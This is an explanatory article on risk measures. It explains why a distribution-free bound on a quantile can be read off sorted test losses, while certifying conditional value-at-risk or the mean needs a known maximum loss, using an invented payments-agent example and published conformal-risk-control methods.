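# Why certifying conditional value-at-risk needs bounded losses while quantile bounds do not

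## What do bounds on a quantile, a mean and a conditional value-at-risk each promise?

A risk measure summarises a distribution of losses in one number. Most of the common ones come from banking and insurance, and machine-learning researchers now use them to describe how badly a predictive system can fail. A quantile, which people in finance call value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss that all but the worst few per cent of outcomes stay within. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over those worst few per cent. From 1,000 independently drawn test losses, a statistician can compute an upper bound on the 95% quantile that holds with 95% confidence, however large a loss might be. The same 1,000 losses give no finite bound with that guarantee on the average of the worst 5%, or on the plain average, unless the statistician knows something beforehand about the size of the largest losses.

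Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has built an AI agent that handles payments. The developer draws 1,000 test tasks at random from the kind of work the agent will do, runs the agent on each, and records the loss in dollars: a transfer to the wrong account, a duplicate refund, a late fee. Sorted from smallest to largest, the 962nd loss is $40 and the last is $400. The developer wants to know about the worst 5% of tasks, and will tolerate a 5% chance that the bound comes out too low. (These two fives have nothing to do with each other. One is a share of tasks, the other a chance of having drawn a misleading sample.)

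### The quantities

The loss on one task is a random variable X, which is never negative and is larger when the outcome is worse. Its cumulative distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) is the probability that the loss is at most x. The quantile function F⁻¹(p) is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ p, so the quantile at level β = 0.95 is the smallest value that at least 95% of losses do not exceed. The mean E[X] is the probability-weighted average of all losses, and it equals the average of F⁻¹(p) over p from 0 to 1.

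CVaR averages the same quantile function over its top stretch only:

CVaR = 1/(1−β) × ∫ F⁻¹(p) dp, with p running from β to 1.

There is another expression for it, with no quantile anywhere in sight:

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[(X−t)₊]/(1−β),

where (X−t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived this minimum form for losses whose distribution has no jumps. They removed the restriction in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), and Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the two expressions agree whenever the mean is finite.

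Conditional value-at-risk at level β is the minimum over t of t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/(1 − β), where X is the loss. With β = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − β) is 20, so raising t by one dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes about 20 × P(X > t) dollars off the second. The sum falls as long as more than 5% of losses exceed t, and it stops falling at the 95% quantile. The minimum is therefore the quantile plus 20 times the expected excess over it.

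Names and notation for CVaR vary. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, lists average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and expected tail loss as synonyms. Some authors index CVaR by the size of the tail, so the CVaR at level 0.05 in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) is the CVaR at β = 0.95 here.

### Same quantile, different tail

Two invented distributions for the payments agent show how far CVaR can move while the quantile stays put. In the mild one, the agent loses nothing on 90% of tasks and $40 on the other 10%. In the severe one, it loses nothing on 90%, $40 on 9.9%, and $2 million on the remaining 0.1%. The 95% quantile is $40 in both. In the mild distribution the worst 5% of tasks all cost $40, so CVaR is $40 as well. In the severe distribution the worst 5% consists of 4.9 percentage points at $40 and 0.1 at $2 million, and the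 average is

(0.049 × 40 + 0.001 × 2,000,000) / 0.05 = $40,039.20,

about a thousand times as much. The minimum form gives the same figure at t = 40: the expected excess is 0.001 × 1,999,960, and 40 plus 20 times that is again $40,039.20.

The severe distribution also shows that CVaR can differ from "the average of losses at or above the quantile", a common shorthand for it. Ten per cent of tasks have losses of $40 or more, twice the intended tail, and those losses average $20,039.60. Only 0.1% of tasks have losses strictly above $40, and those average $2 million. Neither figure is the average of the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev solve this by counting only enough of the probability at the quantile to make the tail exactly 1−β. The problem arises in practice because many real losses share the same value, since amounts are round and scores are whole numbers.

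### Why people want CVaR

Value-at-risk, in Rockafellar and Uryasev's words, "provides no handle on the extent of the losses" past its threshold. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain that value-at-risk gives the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, which they find a strange thing to want to know, while CVaR gives the expected loss in those cases.

The quantile of combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate quantiles. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses $100 with probability 3%. Each has a 95% quantile of zero, because it loses nothing 97% of the time. Together they lose $100 with probability 6%, so the 95% quantile of the pair is $100. The 95% CVaR is $60 for each bond and $100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of $120. Risk theorists call a measure *coherent* if its value for combined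 risks never exceeds the sum of its separate values and it meets a few milder conditions. CVaR is coherent and the quantile is not. CVaR also changes continuously with the level, while the quantile can jump. In the severe distribution, the quantile is $40 at every level from just above 90% up to 99.9%, and $2 million at every higher level.

The motive is much the same in machine learning. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) want to control CVaR in *Conformal Risk Training* because many applications are sensitive to rare large losses that an average dilutes. One of their test problems is operating a battery that buys and sells electricity.

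A quantile is enough when every loss above some threshold is equally bad, because then only the frequency of such losses matters. CVaR also reflects how large those losses are, which makes it hard to measure when a few rare losses account for most of its value. In the severe distribution, one task in a thousand contributes $40,000 of the $40,039.20 CVaR.

### Weighting the quantiles

The mean, the quantile and CVaR all belong to one family. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, whose method returns in later sections, work with every measure of the form

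R(F) = ∫ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1,

where the weight ψ(p) is never negative and integrates to 1. Choosing a measure then amounts to choosing how much weight each level of the loss distribution gets. The family includes a compromise between a quantile and CVaR, the VaR interval, which averages the quantiles between two levels and leaves out the extreme top.

| Measure | Weight ψ(p) | Mild distribution | Severe distribution |
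|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 at every level | $4 | $2,003.96 |
| 95% quantile | all of it at p = 0.95 | $40 | $40 |
| VaR interval, 0.95 to 0.99 | 25 between the two levels, 0 elsewhere | $40 | $40 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 20 from 0.95 up to 1, 0 below | $40 | $40,039.20 |

The measures that differ between the columns are those that put weight on levels all the way up to 1.

The choice of measure also affects which system a developer would pick, though the effect was modest in experiments by Snell and colleagues. They tuned the threshold of an image-recognition system on a loss between 0 and 1. The threshold with the lowest upper bound on the mean had bounds of 0.088 on the mean and 0.472 on CVaR. Choosing the threshold with the lowest CVaR bound instead lowered that bound to 0.453 but raised the bound on the mean to 0.107.

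### What a certificate is

So far F has been known. The developer has only the 1,000 losses. A certificate for a risk measure R is a rule U that turns n sampled losses into a number, such that

P( R(F) ≤ U(X₁, …, Xₙ) ) ≥ 1−δ for every distribution F in a stated class,

at the n the developer actually has. Snell and colleagues state their guarantees in this form.

The probability is over the random draw of test tasks. The agent's true CVaR is fixed but unknown, while U varies with the sample. With δ = 0.05, if many developers each tested the same agent on their own 1,000 tasks, at most about one in twenty should get a bound below the true CVaR. The losses have to be independent draws from the distribution of interest. If fraudsters change their methods next month, the certificate will still apply only to the old mix of tasks.

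The demanding part of the definition is that the rule must work for every distribution in the stated class. The developer cannot tell in advance whether the agent follows the mild distribution, the severe one or something else. The class might contain all distributions, all those on a known range, or all those with a variance below some figure. A certificate is *distribution-free* when the class is broad and assumes no particular shape. A rule that always reports infinity meets the definition for any class, so when statisticians call a measure impossible to certify over some class, they mean that no rule with useful finite answers meets it.

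Three other things can look like certificates, most commonly an estimate. To estimate CVaR from the payments data, the developer would average the worst 50 of the 1,000 losses, which is the estimator Acerbi and Tasche describe. This estimate can't exceed $400, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it, and it comes with no stated probability of being at least the true CVaR. For a sample of 1,000 from the severe distribution, the estimate is $40 if the sample contains no $2 million loss, $40,039.20 if it contains one, and $80,038.40 if it contains two.

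Some guarantees hold only in the limit as n grows. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the average of the worst 5% of a sample converges to the true CVaR with probability 1 if the mean loss is finite, even if losses have no maximum. But for any fixed n, the average is still far off for some distributions with a finite mean, so a developer with 1,000 tasks cannot use the theorem to certify CVaR.

Yeh and colleagues give a guarantee that holds at the actual sample size n. Their procedure keeps the CVaR of the next loss below a target, with the CVaR taken over the random draw of the calibration data as well as the next task. But a developer has only one calibration sample, and an unlucky one may lead to a setting whose own CVaR is over the target. No δ limits how often this happens.

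### What each certificate would give the developer

A 95% quantile certificate of $40 would let the developer state, with 95% confidence, that no more than one task in twenty costs over $40, but it would not limit how much those tasks cost. A certificate for the mean would help with budgeting, because multiplying the certified bound by the number of tasks bounds the expected total cost. A certificate for CVaR would limit the average cost of the worst 5% of tasks, which is roughly what an insurer or a regulator worried about large losses would want.

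A bound on one of these quantities can also give a bound on another. CVaR is never smaller than the mean or the quantile at the same level, so a bound on CVaR bounds both. For non-negative losses, setting t = 0 in the minimum form shows that CVaR is at most E[X]/(1−β), or 20 times the mean at β = 0.95. A finite bound on either the mean or CVaR of such a loss therefore gives a finite bound on the other. A bound on the mean also bounds the quantile, through Markov's inequality (at most a fraction 1/k of non-negative losses can reach k times the mean), though such conversions can be very loose. When Snell and colleagues bounded a quantile with a method built for the mean, they got 0.968, compared with 0.166 from a method that works directly from the sorted losses. The quantile on test data was about 0.15.

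A quantile bound alone does not bound the mean or CVaR, as the mild and severe distributions show. We can bound them if we also have a *ceiling*, meaning a number B that is known before anyone looks at the data and that the loss never exceeds (P(X ≤ B) = 1). Yeh and colleagues assume such a ceiling. The $400 at the top of the developer's list is the largest loss in 1,000 tries, but it is not a ceiling, because the next task may cost more. A certificate for CVaR needs either B or another assumption that limits the largest losses, while a certificate for the quantile does not need B.

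## Why do sorted losses bound a quantile with no maximum?

The certificate for a quantile is one of the n sampled losses. The developer fixes a position k before looking at the data, sorts the losses from smallest to largest, and reports the k-th loss, X(k), called the k-th order statistic. In the payments example, k was 962 and the 962nd loss was $40. The developer can compute k from n, β and δ alone, and it must be large enough that X(k) rarely falls below the true quantile.

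### Counting the losses below the quantile

The certificate X(k) is too low when it is less than q, the β-quantile of the loss distribution F. Because the losses are sorted, this happens exactly when at least k of them are less than q. For example, if the 962nd loss is less than q, so are the 961 before it.

How many of the n losses are likely to fall below q? By definition q is the smallest value at which F reaches β, so F(x) is less than β at every x below q. The probability P(X < q) is the limit of F(x) as x rises towards q, and it is therefore at most β. The losses are independent, so the number of them below q follows a binomial distribution with n trials and a success probability of at most β. A lower success probability only makes high counts rarer, so the worst case is β itself:

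P(X(k) < q) ≤ P(Binomial(n, β) ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) βⁱ (1−β)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from k to n.

The developer chooses the smallest k that makes the right-hand side at most δ. F does not appear on that side, so the same k works for every loss distribution. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (Jang and Candès, 2023) gives essentially this proof and places no condition on F.

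For the payments agent, n = 1,000 and β = 0.95. On average, at most 950 losses fall below q, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability that at least 961 fall below q can be as high as 5.98%, more than the developer will tolerate. For at least 962, the probability is at most 4.33%, so k = 962 and the certificate is $40.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting error margins on a model's predictions, also takes a threshold from a sorted list, but at a lower position. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the standard method, which uses the value at position β(n+1), rounded up. Here that is the 951st loss. The next loss then stays within the threshold with probability at least 95%, averaged over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. But if losses had a continuous distribution, the 951st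 loss would be too low to bound the 95% quantile in about 48% of samples. The developer uses the 962nd loss instead, which reduces that to 4.33%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that F(X(k)), the true share of losses that do not exceed X(k), follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution when F is continuous and tends to be higher when F is not. For k = 962 and n = 1,000, that distribution has a mean of 96.1% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. To be safe about the 95% quantile, the developer therefore typically reports a slightly higher value, near the 96% quantile.

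The quantile bound requires independent losses. Suppose a payment processor is down one day in ten, and every task costs $500 on those days and nothing on other days. Over the long run 10% of tasks cost $500, so the 95% quantile is $500. A developer who runs all 1,000 tests on a single day has a 90% chance of seeing only zeros and certifying a quantile of $0. These losses are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability is enough for the averaged guarantee of conformal prediction, but that a guarantee with a δ needs independent draws.

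### Ties and whole-number losses

The derivation above never used continuity, so the bound also holds for discrete losses, such as round dollar amounts or whole-number harm scores. Even so, manuals often restrict the method to continuous losses. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, a chapter from the manual of a statistics package, warns that distribution-free limits "should not be used with discrete data". This warning includes quantile bounds, since the chapter notes that a one-sided tolerance limit is the same thing as a confidence limit for a quantile.

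Continuity makes the bound exact. If F has no jumps, P(X < q) equals β, and the chance of a certificate that is too low equals the binomial probability. If F jumps at q, P(X < q) can be smaller than β, and the chance of failure is then smaller too. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) assumes continuity to find the smallest sample size that works, though finding one that is merely sufficient would not require that assumption. The smallest size is 1,483 for the range from the smallest to the largest observation to contain 99.5% of outcomes with 99.5% confidence. *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) also starts from a continuous distribution, but it explains that the binomial probabilities come from the definition of a quantile and do not depend on properties of the data.

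The mild distribution from the payments example shows how large the difference can be. Its quantile q is $40, but only 90% of losses fall below that. The certificate is too low only if at least 962 of the 1,000 tasks cost nothing. The expected number is 900, and the probability of reaching 962 is less than one in a hundred billion. This extra safety does not make the certificate higher than necessary, because it equals q in practically every sample.

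Ties do affect how the developer should word the result. The certificate supports the claim that at least 95% of tasks cost $40 *or less*. The claim that at least 95% cost less than $40 would be false in the mild distribution, where only 90% do. For a continuous loss, the two claims are equivalent.

These results date back to at least 1945, when Scheffe and Tukey published *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*. They noted that earlier work on quantile intervals had assumed a continuous density, showed that a continuous distribution function was enough, and then modified the intervals to hold for any distribution function.

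Jang and Candès found an extreme case of ties in a dataset of California house prices, which records no price above $500,001. Near the University of California, Los Angeles, so many homes were recorded at that price that the interval for the local median ran from $500,001 to $500,001. This interval is fine for the median recorded price, but the median actual price could be anywhere above it.

Even for a continuous loss, the failure probability is 4.33% rather than 5%, because k has to be a whole number. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025), which is about measuring the performance of machine-learning models, points out that intervals of this kind usually exceed their stated confidence for that reason. A developer could make the failure probability exactly 5% by randomising, reporting the 961st loss about two times in five and the 962nd otherwise. But few people would want a safety figure that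 depends on a random choice, and randomising would lower the reported loss by at most one place in a list of a thousand.

### One threshold at a time

The quantile bound can also be read as a bound on a mean. For any threshold c, the β-quantile is at most c exactly when P(X > c) is at most 1−β. Let Y be 1 if the loss X exceeds c and 0 otherwise, so that the mean of Y is P(X > c). The developer has no ceiling for X, but Y is at most 1 however large the loss is.

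At most 38 of the 1,000 losses exceed the threshold c = $40. If more than 5% of all tasks cost over $40, a sample would have 38 or fewer such losses less than 4.33% of the time. This is the same as the earlier calculation, because 38 or fewer losses above $40 means 962 or more at or below it.

The bound needs no correction for the developer choosing $40 after seeing the data, even though the argument treats c as fixed and searching through many thresholds usually calls for one. Every threshold that is too low lies below q, and the developer can choose one only if at least 962 losses are below q. Every bad choice therefore requires the same event, which has probability at most 4.33%.

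Other bounds on the mean of a variable between 0 and 1 would also work, but they are looser. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for bounding average losses, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the sample average. For the developer that is 3.9 percentage points, so 38 exceedances in 1,000 would give a bound of 7.7% on the rate, and the developer would have to go up to the 989th loss to certify the 95% quantile. The bound is looser because it has to hold for every variable between 0 and 1, including ones that vary far more than a rare yes-or-no event, while the binomial calculation uses the exact distribution of the count. In the image-recognition experiment where a bound from the sorted losses came to 0.166, Snell and colleagues got 0.287 from the DKW inequality, whose margin has the same form as Hoeffding's.

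Replacing X with Y also explains why a rare catastrophe cannot disrupt the quantile bound. If a fraction ε of tasks changes from harmless to catastrophic, the mean of Y rises by at most ε, while the mean of X rises by ε times the size of the catastrophe.

### Multiplying the largest losses by a million

If the developer found a unit error in the logs and the 38 largest losses should all have been a million times higher, the worst task would have cost $400 million, but the certificate would still be $40 and still valid.

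This follows from a property of sorted lists that Angelopoulos and colleagues state for any function that never decreases. Applying such a function to every loss keeps the losses in order, so the new k-th loss is the function applied to the old k-th loss. The function here leaves losses of up to $40 unchanged and multiplies larger ones by a million. The 962nd loss is $40, so it doesn't change. If the error had also multiplied the 962nd loss, the certificate would have become $40 million.

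The bound therefore holds even for losses with an infinite mean. But a developer who compared agents by this certificate alone would have no reason to prefer an agent whose worst task costs $400 to one whose worst task costs $400 million.

### How many losses a finite bound needs

The highest position in the list is k = n, the largest loss. The largest loss is below q only if all n losses are, which has probability at most βⁿ. So even the largest loss is a valid certificate only if βⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln β. For β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this gives n ≥ 59, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. For β = 0.99 and the same δ, it gives n ≥ 299.

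| Quantile level β | Smallest n for a finite bound, δ = 0.05 | Position of the bound among 1,000 losses | Losses ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 916th | 84 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 962nd | 38 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 996th | 4 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | none | – |

Engineers call this condition Wilks' formula, after a 1941 paper. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) uses it to calculate how many measurements are needed, listing 459 for the 99% quantile at 99% confidence. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) also describes a second-order version, which uses the second-largest value as the bound. This version raises the minimum number of measurements for the 95% quantile at 95% confidence from 59 to 93, but a single outlier no longer determines the bound.

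With fewer losses than the minimum, the quantile bound is infinite. Jang and Candès get this result by defining X(n+1) as infinity. Some intervals in their simulations were based on only a handful of observations, and with four observations a 90% interval for a median covers the whole real line. NCSS leaves the cells blank instead. Its worked example has 20 heights, the tallest 79, and shows no distribution-free upper bound for the 90%, 95% or 99% quantile. A neighbouring column, calculated by assuming that heights follow a normal distribution, gives 82.3 for the 95% quantile and 89.9 for the 99%. Both are above every height in the data, and their accuracy depends on the normal assumption.

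Without a known maximum loss, no rule can always give a finite bound on the 95% quantile from 58 test tasks and be right at least 95% of the time. Suppose a rule returns a finite number u when all 58 losses are zero. Now take an agent that loses nothing on slightly less than 95% of tasks and some amount M larger than u on the rest. Its 95% quantile is M. The probability that all 58 losses are zero is just under 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, and each time that happens the rule returns u, which is too low. The rule can therefore fail more than 5% of the time. A developer who knew that losses could not exceed B could correctly report B for such a sample. With 59 or more losses, the 95% quantile has a finite bound even without a known maximum.

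For the payments agent, 1,000 losses are enough to bound quantiles up to a level of about 99.7%, where the certificate is the largest loss, $400. In the severe distribution, the $2 million losses sit above the 99.9% level, where this sample cannot give a finite bound. More data would raise the highest level that can be bounded, but at δ = 0.05 that level is roughly 1 − 3/n for n losses, which is always below 1. CVaR gives full weight to every level from there up to 1.

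## Where does the maximum enter a bound on conditional value-at-risk?

To certify CVaR from 1,000 test losses, a method needs an upper bound on the loss quantiles above about the 99.7% level, which the test losses cannot provide. Most published methods use the maximum possible loss, B. They differ in how much of the tail they set to B, and in one, B appears only in a theorem's assumptions.

Suppose the payments agent works through a system that cannot lose more than $2 million on any one task, so B = $2 million. The severe distribution from the earlier example stays within this limit because its largest loss is exactly $2 million.

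### Completing a confidence band

Quantile Risk Control, the method of Snell and colleagues, starts with a confidence band, a curve that lies below the distribution function F everywhere with probability at least 1−δ. Before looking at the data, the developer fixes n heights b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, all below 1, such that with probability at least 1−δ, F(X(i)) ≥ bᵢ for every i, where X(i) is the i-th smallest loss. Since F never decreases, it stays at or above bᵢ from X(i) until the next sorted loss, so the heights form a staircase below F. A lower distribution function has higher quantiles at every level, so the CVaR of the staircase is an upper bound on the true CVaR.

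At the largest observed loss, the staircase has only reached bₙ, and it still has to get to 1. Theorem 5 of the paper completes it by keeping it at bₙ up to a value that the loss cannot exceed, which is B, and putting all the leftover probability 1−bₙ there. Written out, the certificate is

[ (b_k − β) X(k) + Σ (bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁) X(i) + (1 − bₙ) B ] / (1−β), with i running from k+1 to n,

where k is the first position whose height is at least β. The last term is the only one that contains B. The bound on the β-quantile from the same staircase is X(k), which doesn't involve B at all. The theorem also allows an infinite upper limit. The staircase is still valid in that case, but its CVaR is infinite.

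The size of the leftover depends on how the developer chooses the heights. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band uses bᵢ = i/n − ε, with a constant margin ε. The DKW inequality allows ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same margin as Hoeffding's, which is 0.0387 here. The leftover is therefore about 0.039, or 77% of the worst 5%, so the CVaR certificate for the payments agent is about $1.55 million. At most $90 of that comes from the 1,000 test results, and the rest comes from the assumed ceiling.

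### Why some bands leave less

A constant margin suits the middle of the distribution but is far too wide at the top. For a continuous loss, F(X(500)) has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a margin of 3.9 points is reasonable. F(X(1000)) has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The largest of 1,000 losses falls below the 96.1% quantile with probability 0.961¹⁰⁰⁰, less than 10⁻¹⁶, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band does not exclude this case.

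The Berk–Jones band fits the margin at each sorted loss X(i) to the spread of F(X(i)). It sets each height bᵢ so that F(X(i)) falls below bᵢ with the same small probability s, and it uses the largest s that keeps the chance of any failure within δ. For the largest loss, F(X(n)) falls below b with probability bⁿ, so bₙ = s^(1/n) and the leftover probability is 1 − s^(1/n).

A single height fails with probability s, so s cannot exceed δ. The probability that at least one of the n heights fails is at most ns, so s never has to be smaller than δ/n. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the leftover is therefore between 0.0030 and 0.0099, or 6% to 20% of the worst 5%. The ceiling then contributes between $120,000 and $394,000 to the agent's certificate.

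Snell and colleagues reduce the leftover further with a truncated version. CVaR at 95% does not depend on quantiles below that level, so they drop the heights that only constrain the lower part of the distribution. Fewer heights then share the same δ, so s can be larger. For the payments agent, no more than 39 heights remain, because even a sorted loss used alone must be the 962nd or later to bound the 95% quantile. The same reasoning as before gives a leftover of at most 0.0066, or 13% of the worst 5%.

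The lower limit stays at 0.0030, which is the 3/n from the quantile bound, and no choice of heights can reduce the ceiling's share of the agent's certificate below about $120,000.

### The effect in an experiment

In their image-recognition experiment, Snell and colleagues compared these bands on CVaR for the worst 10% of images. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so B = 1. Each of 1,000 trials used 500 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing, and each method picked the best of 500 thresholds.

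| Method | CVaR guarantee | CVaR on test images |
|---|---|---|
| DKW at 50 separate levels | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov band | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Order statistics at 50 separate levels | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones band | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones band | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The leftover accounts for most of these differences. Covering all 500 thresholds at once requires each bound to hold with δ = 0.05/500 = 0.0001. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin for 500 losses is then 0.096, which is 96% of the worst 10%. So about 0.96 of the 0.971 comes from probability placed at a loss of 1, and the remaining 0.01 comes from the calibration images.

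The DKW result is worse because the experiment applies the inequality separately at 50 levels and divides δ by 50 again, although DKW already covers all levels together. That raises the margin to 0.115, more than the whole tail. Every threshold gets a guarantee of exactly 1, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. The realised 0.500 is the loss from predicting either every object in every image or none.

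For the Berk–Jones bands, the leftover is at least 0.018, so at least 0.18 of even the best guarantee, 0.419, comes from the ceiling rather than from the system's behavior. In this experiment, no CVaR guarantee was too low in any of the 1,000 trials, although a δ of 0.05 would have allowed about 50 failures.

For the VaR interval from 0.85 to 0.95, the band truncated at both ends guarantees 0.182, about a third above the realised 0.137, while the best CVaR guarantee is twice the realised value. But a loose band can bring the maximum loss into the bound even when the interval stops at 0.95. Above a level of about 0.904, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has no observed losses left to use, so it sets every quantile to the maximum of 1, and its guarantee rises to 0.581.

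### Filling in the unseen loss

Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, uses B in a different place. Its purpose is to tune a setting λ so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a target α. For the payments agent, λ might be the largest payment that it can make without human approval. Each task i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) that can only grow as λ rises. The method takes the largest λ for which

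[ B + Σ Lᵢ(λ) ] / (n+1) ≤ α, with i running from 1 to n.

This is an average over n+1 losses, of which the developer has seen n. B stands in for the one that hasn't happened yet.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) includes a proof that shows why the method needs this substitution. If the developer could see all n+1 losses, it would be enough to choose the largest λ that keeps their average within α. The losses are exchangeable, so the next one is equally likely to be any of the n+1, and its expected value equals the expected average. In practice one loss is missing. Replacing it with the maximum gives a λ that would keep the average within α whatever the missing loss turned out to be. This λ is at least as cautious as the one the developer would have chosen after seeing every loss, and a more cautious λ never increases a loss.

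Angelopoulos's main theorem is that a tuning method controls risk if adding or removing one data point hardly changes its losses. He uses the maximum loss only to show that a particular method has this stability, not to prove the theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, the maximum adds the term 1/(n+1) to the bound.

Yeh and colleagues let the ceiling depend on the setting by replacing B with a function B(λ). This suits the payments agent, because if it can lose no more than the payment itself, a $5,000 limit on unapproved payments gives a ceiling of $5,000. A small example by Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, shows how much this can help. In their notation, a higher λ is more cautious. Every loss is either 1−λ or half of that, the target is 1/2, and there are two calibration cases, both with loss 1−λ. The method has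 to choose λ = 3/4 with a fixed ceiling of 1, but it can choose λ = 1/2 with B(λ) = 1−λ.

Bai and Ramdas also improve the method. For each value the missing case could take, they calculate how much of the permitted loss the method leaves unused, and use that amount to choose a less cautious setting. In a test on image classification with 50 calibration images and a target loss of 15%, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average number of labels the system had to list for an image fell from 10.77 to 8.92. Their procedure still assumes a known maximum loss.

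### Extending the substitution to CVaR

Yeh and colleagues extend conformal risk control to CVaR with the minimum form. Any fixed t in that form gives an upper bound on CVaR. The bound is an expected value, so conformal risk control can handle it once each loss X has been replaced by t + (X−t)₊/(1−β). The ceiling goes through the same transformation. For t below B, the condition on λ becomes

t + [ (B−t) + Σ (Lᵢ(λ)−t)₊ ] / ((1−β)(n+1)) ≤ α.

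The ceiling now contributes (B−t)/((1−β)(n+1)), about 1/(1−β) times as much as it did for the mean. For the payments agent with t = $40, this is $1,999,960/50.05, or about $40,000. The developer has to choose t without using the calibration losses. Yeh and colleagues suggest using separate data, such as the training set. If t is chosen poorly, the method is still valid but overcautious.

The paper also proves a version for CVaR in which some losses rise with λ while others fall. The ceiling also matters here because t must lie between B at the lowest setting and the target α. If B at that setting exceeds α, no such t exists and the theorem provides no guarantee.

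The $40,000 is a third of the smallest contribution a band could achieve, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration samples and has no δ. Suppose, for a fixed λ, that 0.2% of the agent's tasks lose $2 million and the rest lose $0 or $40, as in the severe distribution. The true 95% CVaR is $80,038. About 13.5% of samples of 1,000 tasks contain no $2 million loss, and the left-hand side of the condition is then only $39,999. Another 27% contain exactly one, which gives $79,958, still slightly too low. The left-hand side averages about $119,900 over all samples, well above the true CVaR, but roughly two in five developers would get a figure below the true CVaR.

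### A formula without B

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a formula that does not contain the ceiling. They start from the average of the worst losses in the sample and add a margin for sampling error:

average of the worst n(1−β) losses + z σ̂/√n.

Here z is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for δ = 0.05. To get σ̂, every loss below the sample's β-quantile is raised to that quantile, and the standard deviation of the result is divided by 1−β. The estimate is an L-statistic, a weighted sum of sorted data.

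The maximum enters through the theorem behind this formula, which assumes that ratings lie between two finite numbers a and b and have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Chen and colleagues say they assume bounded ratings for simplicity and that a longer proof could relax this. They promise finite-sample control in their introduction, but they prove only that the probability of success reaches at least 1−δ in the limit as n grows.

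The severe distribution shows how wrong the bound can be before that limit. About 37% of samples of 1,000 tasks contain no $2 million loss. In those samples, the worst 50 losses are all $40. Raising the smaller losses to the 95% quantile makes every value $40, so σ̂ is zero and the bound is $40, while the true CVaR is $40,039. The severe distribution has jumps and gaps, which the theorem rules out, but smoothing it slightly would satisfy the conditions and barely change these figures. The losses have a maximum of $2 million, as the theorem requires, but the formula doesn't use its size, so it adds nothing for a large loss missing from the sample.

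### Testing the formula on toxicity scores

Chen and colleagues tested their method on toxic text from a language model. They took 10,000 prompts from a public collection, generated 40 responses to each with LLaMA 2 7B, and kept at most 32 varied responses per prompt. The method chooses a cutoff λ on an automatic toxicity score and accepts the responses that score below it. The loss for each prompt is the worst human rating among the accepted responses, and the goal is to keep the CVaR of this loss low.

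Chen and colleagues scored these responses with an existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, in place of the human raters. They retrained versions of Detoxify on skewed data and used those versions' scores as the imperfect automatic score. The rank correlation between the original and retrained classifiers' scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the retrained version.

They chose the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest, using 95% confidence and CVaR over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. The three methods they compared, the L-statistic, a DKW band and a Berk–Jones band, all kept the realised CVaR below the target. Because the L-statistic came closest to the target, it rejected the fewest responses, and a user would need to generate fewer of them before getting one that passes. Its advantage grew as the tail got smaller. Users would also need fewer responses when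 the automatic score agreed better with the "human" one. They ran the Berk–Jones version only three times, compared with 15 for the others, because it was slow to compute.

Chen and colleagues complete both the DKW and Berk–Jones bands by placing the remaining probability at the top of the score range, which helps explain why the tail size mattered. With 6,000 prompts, the remainder for the DKW band is 0.0175, which is 3.5% of the tail when CVaR covers the worst half of prompts but 17.5% when it covers the worst tenth. For the Berk–Jones band, it is at most 0.002, or 2% of the worst tenth. Chen and colleagues also point out that a band is looser than they need because it bounds every weighted average of quantiles at once, while the L-statistic targets only one.

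A normal approximation suits these conditions because the worst tenth of 6,000 prompts contains 600 losses, and no score can be large enough for a few missing ones to change the average much. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a distribution like the severe one, where one task in a thousand accounts for nearly all of the CVaR.

### Counting where new losses fall

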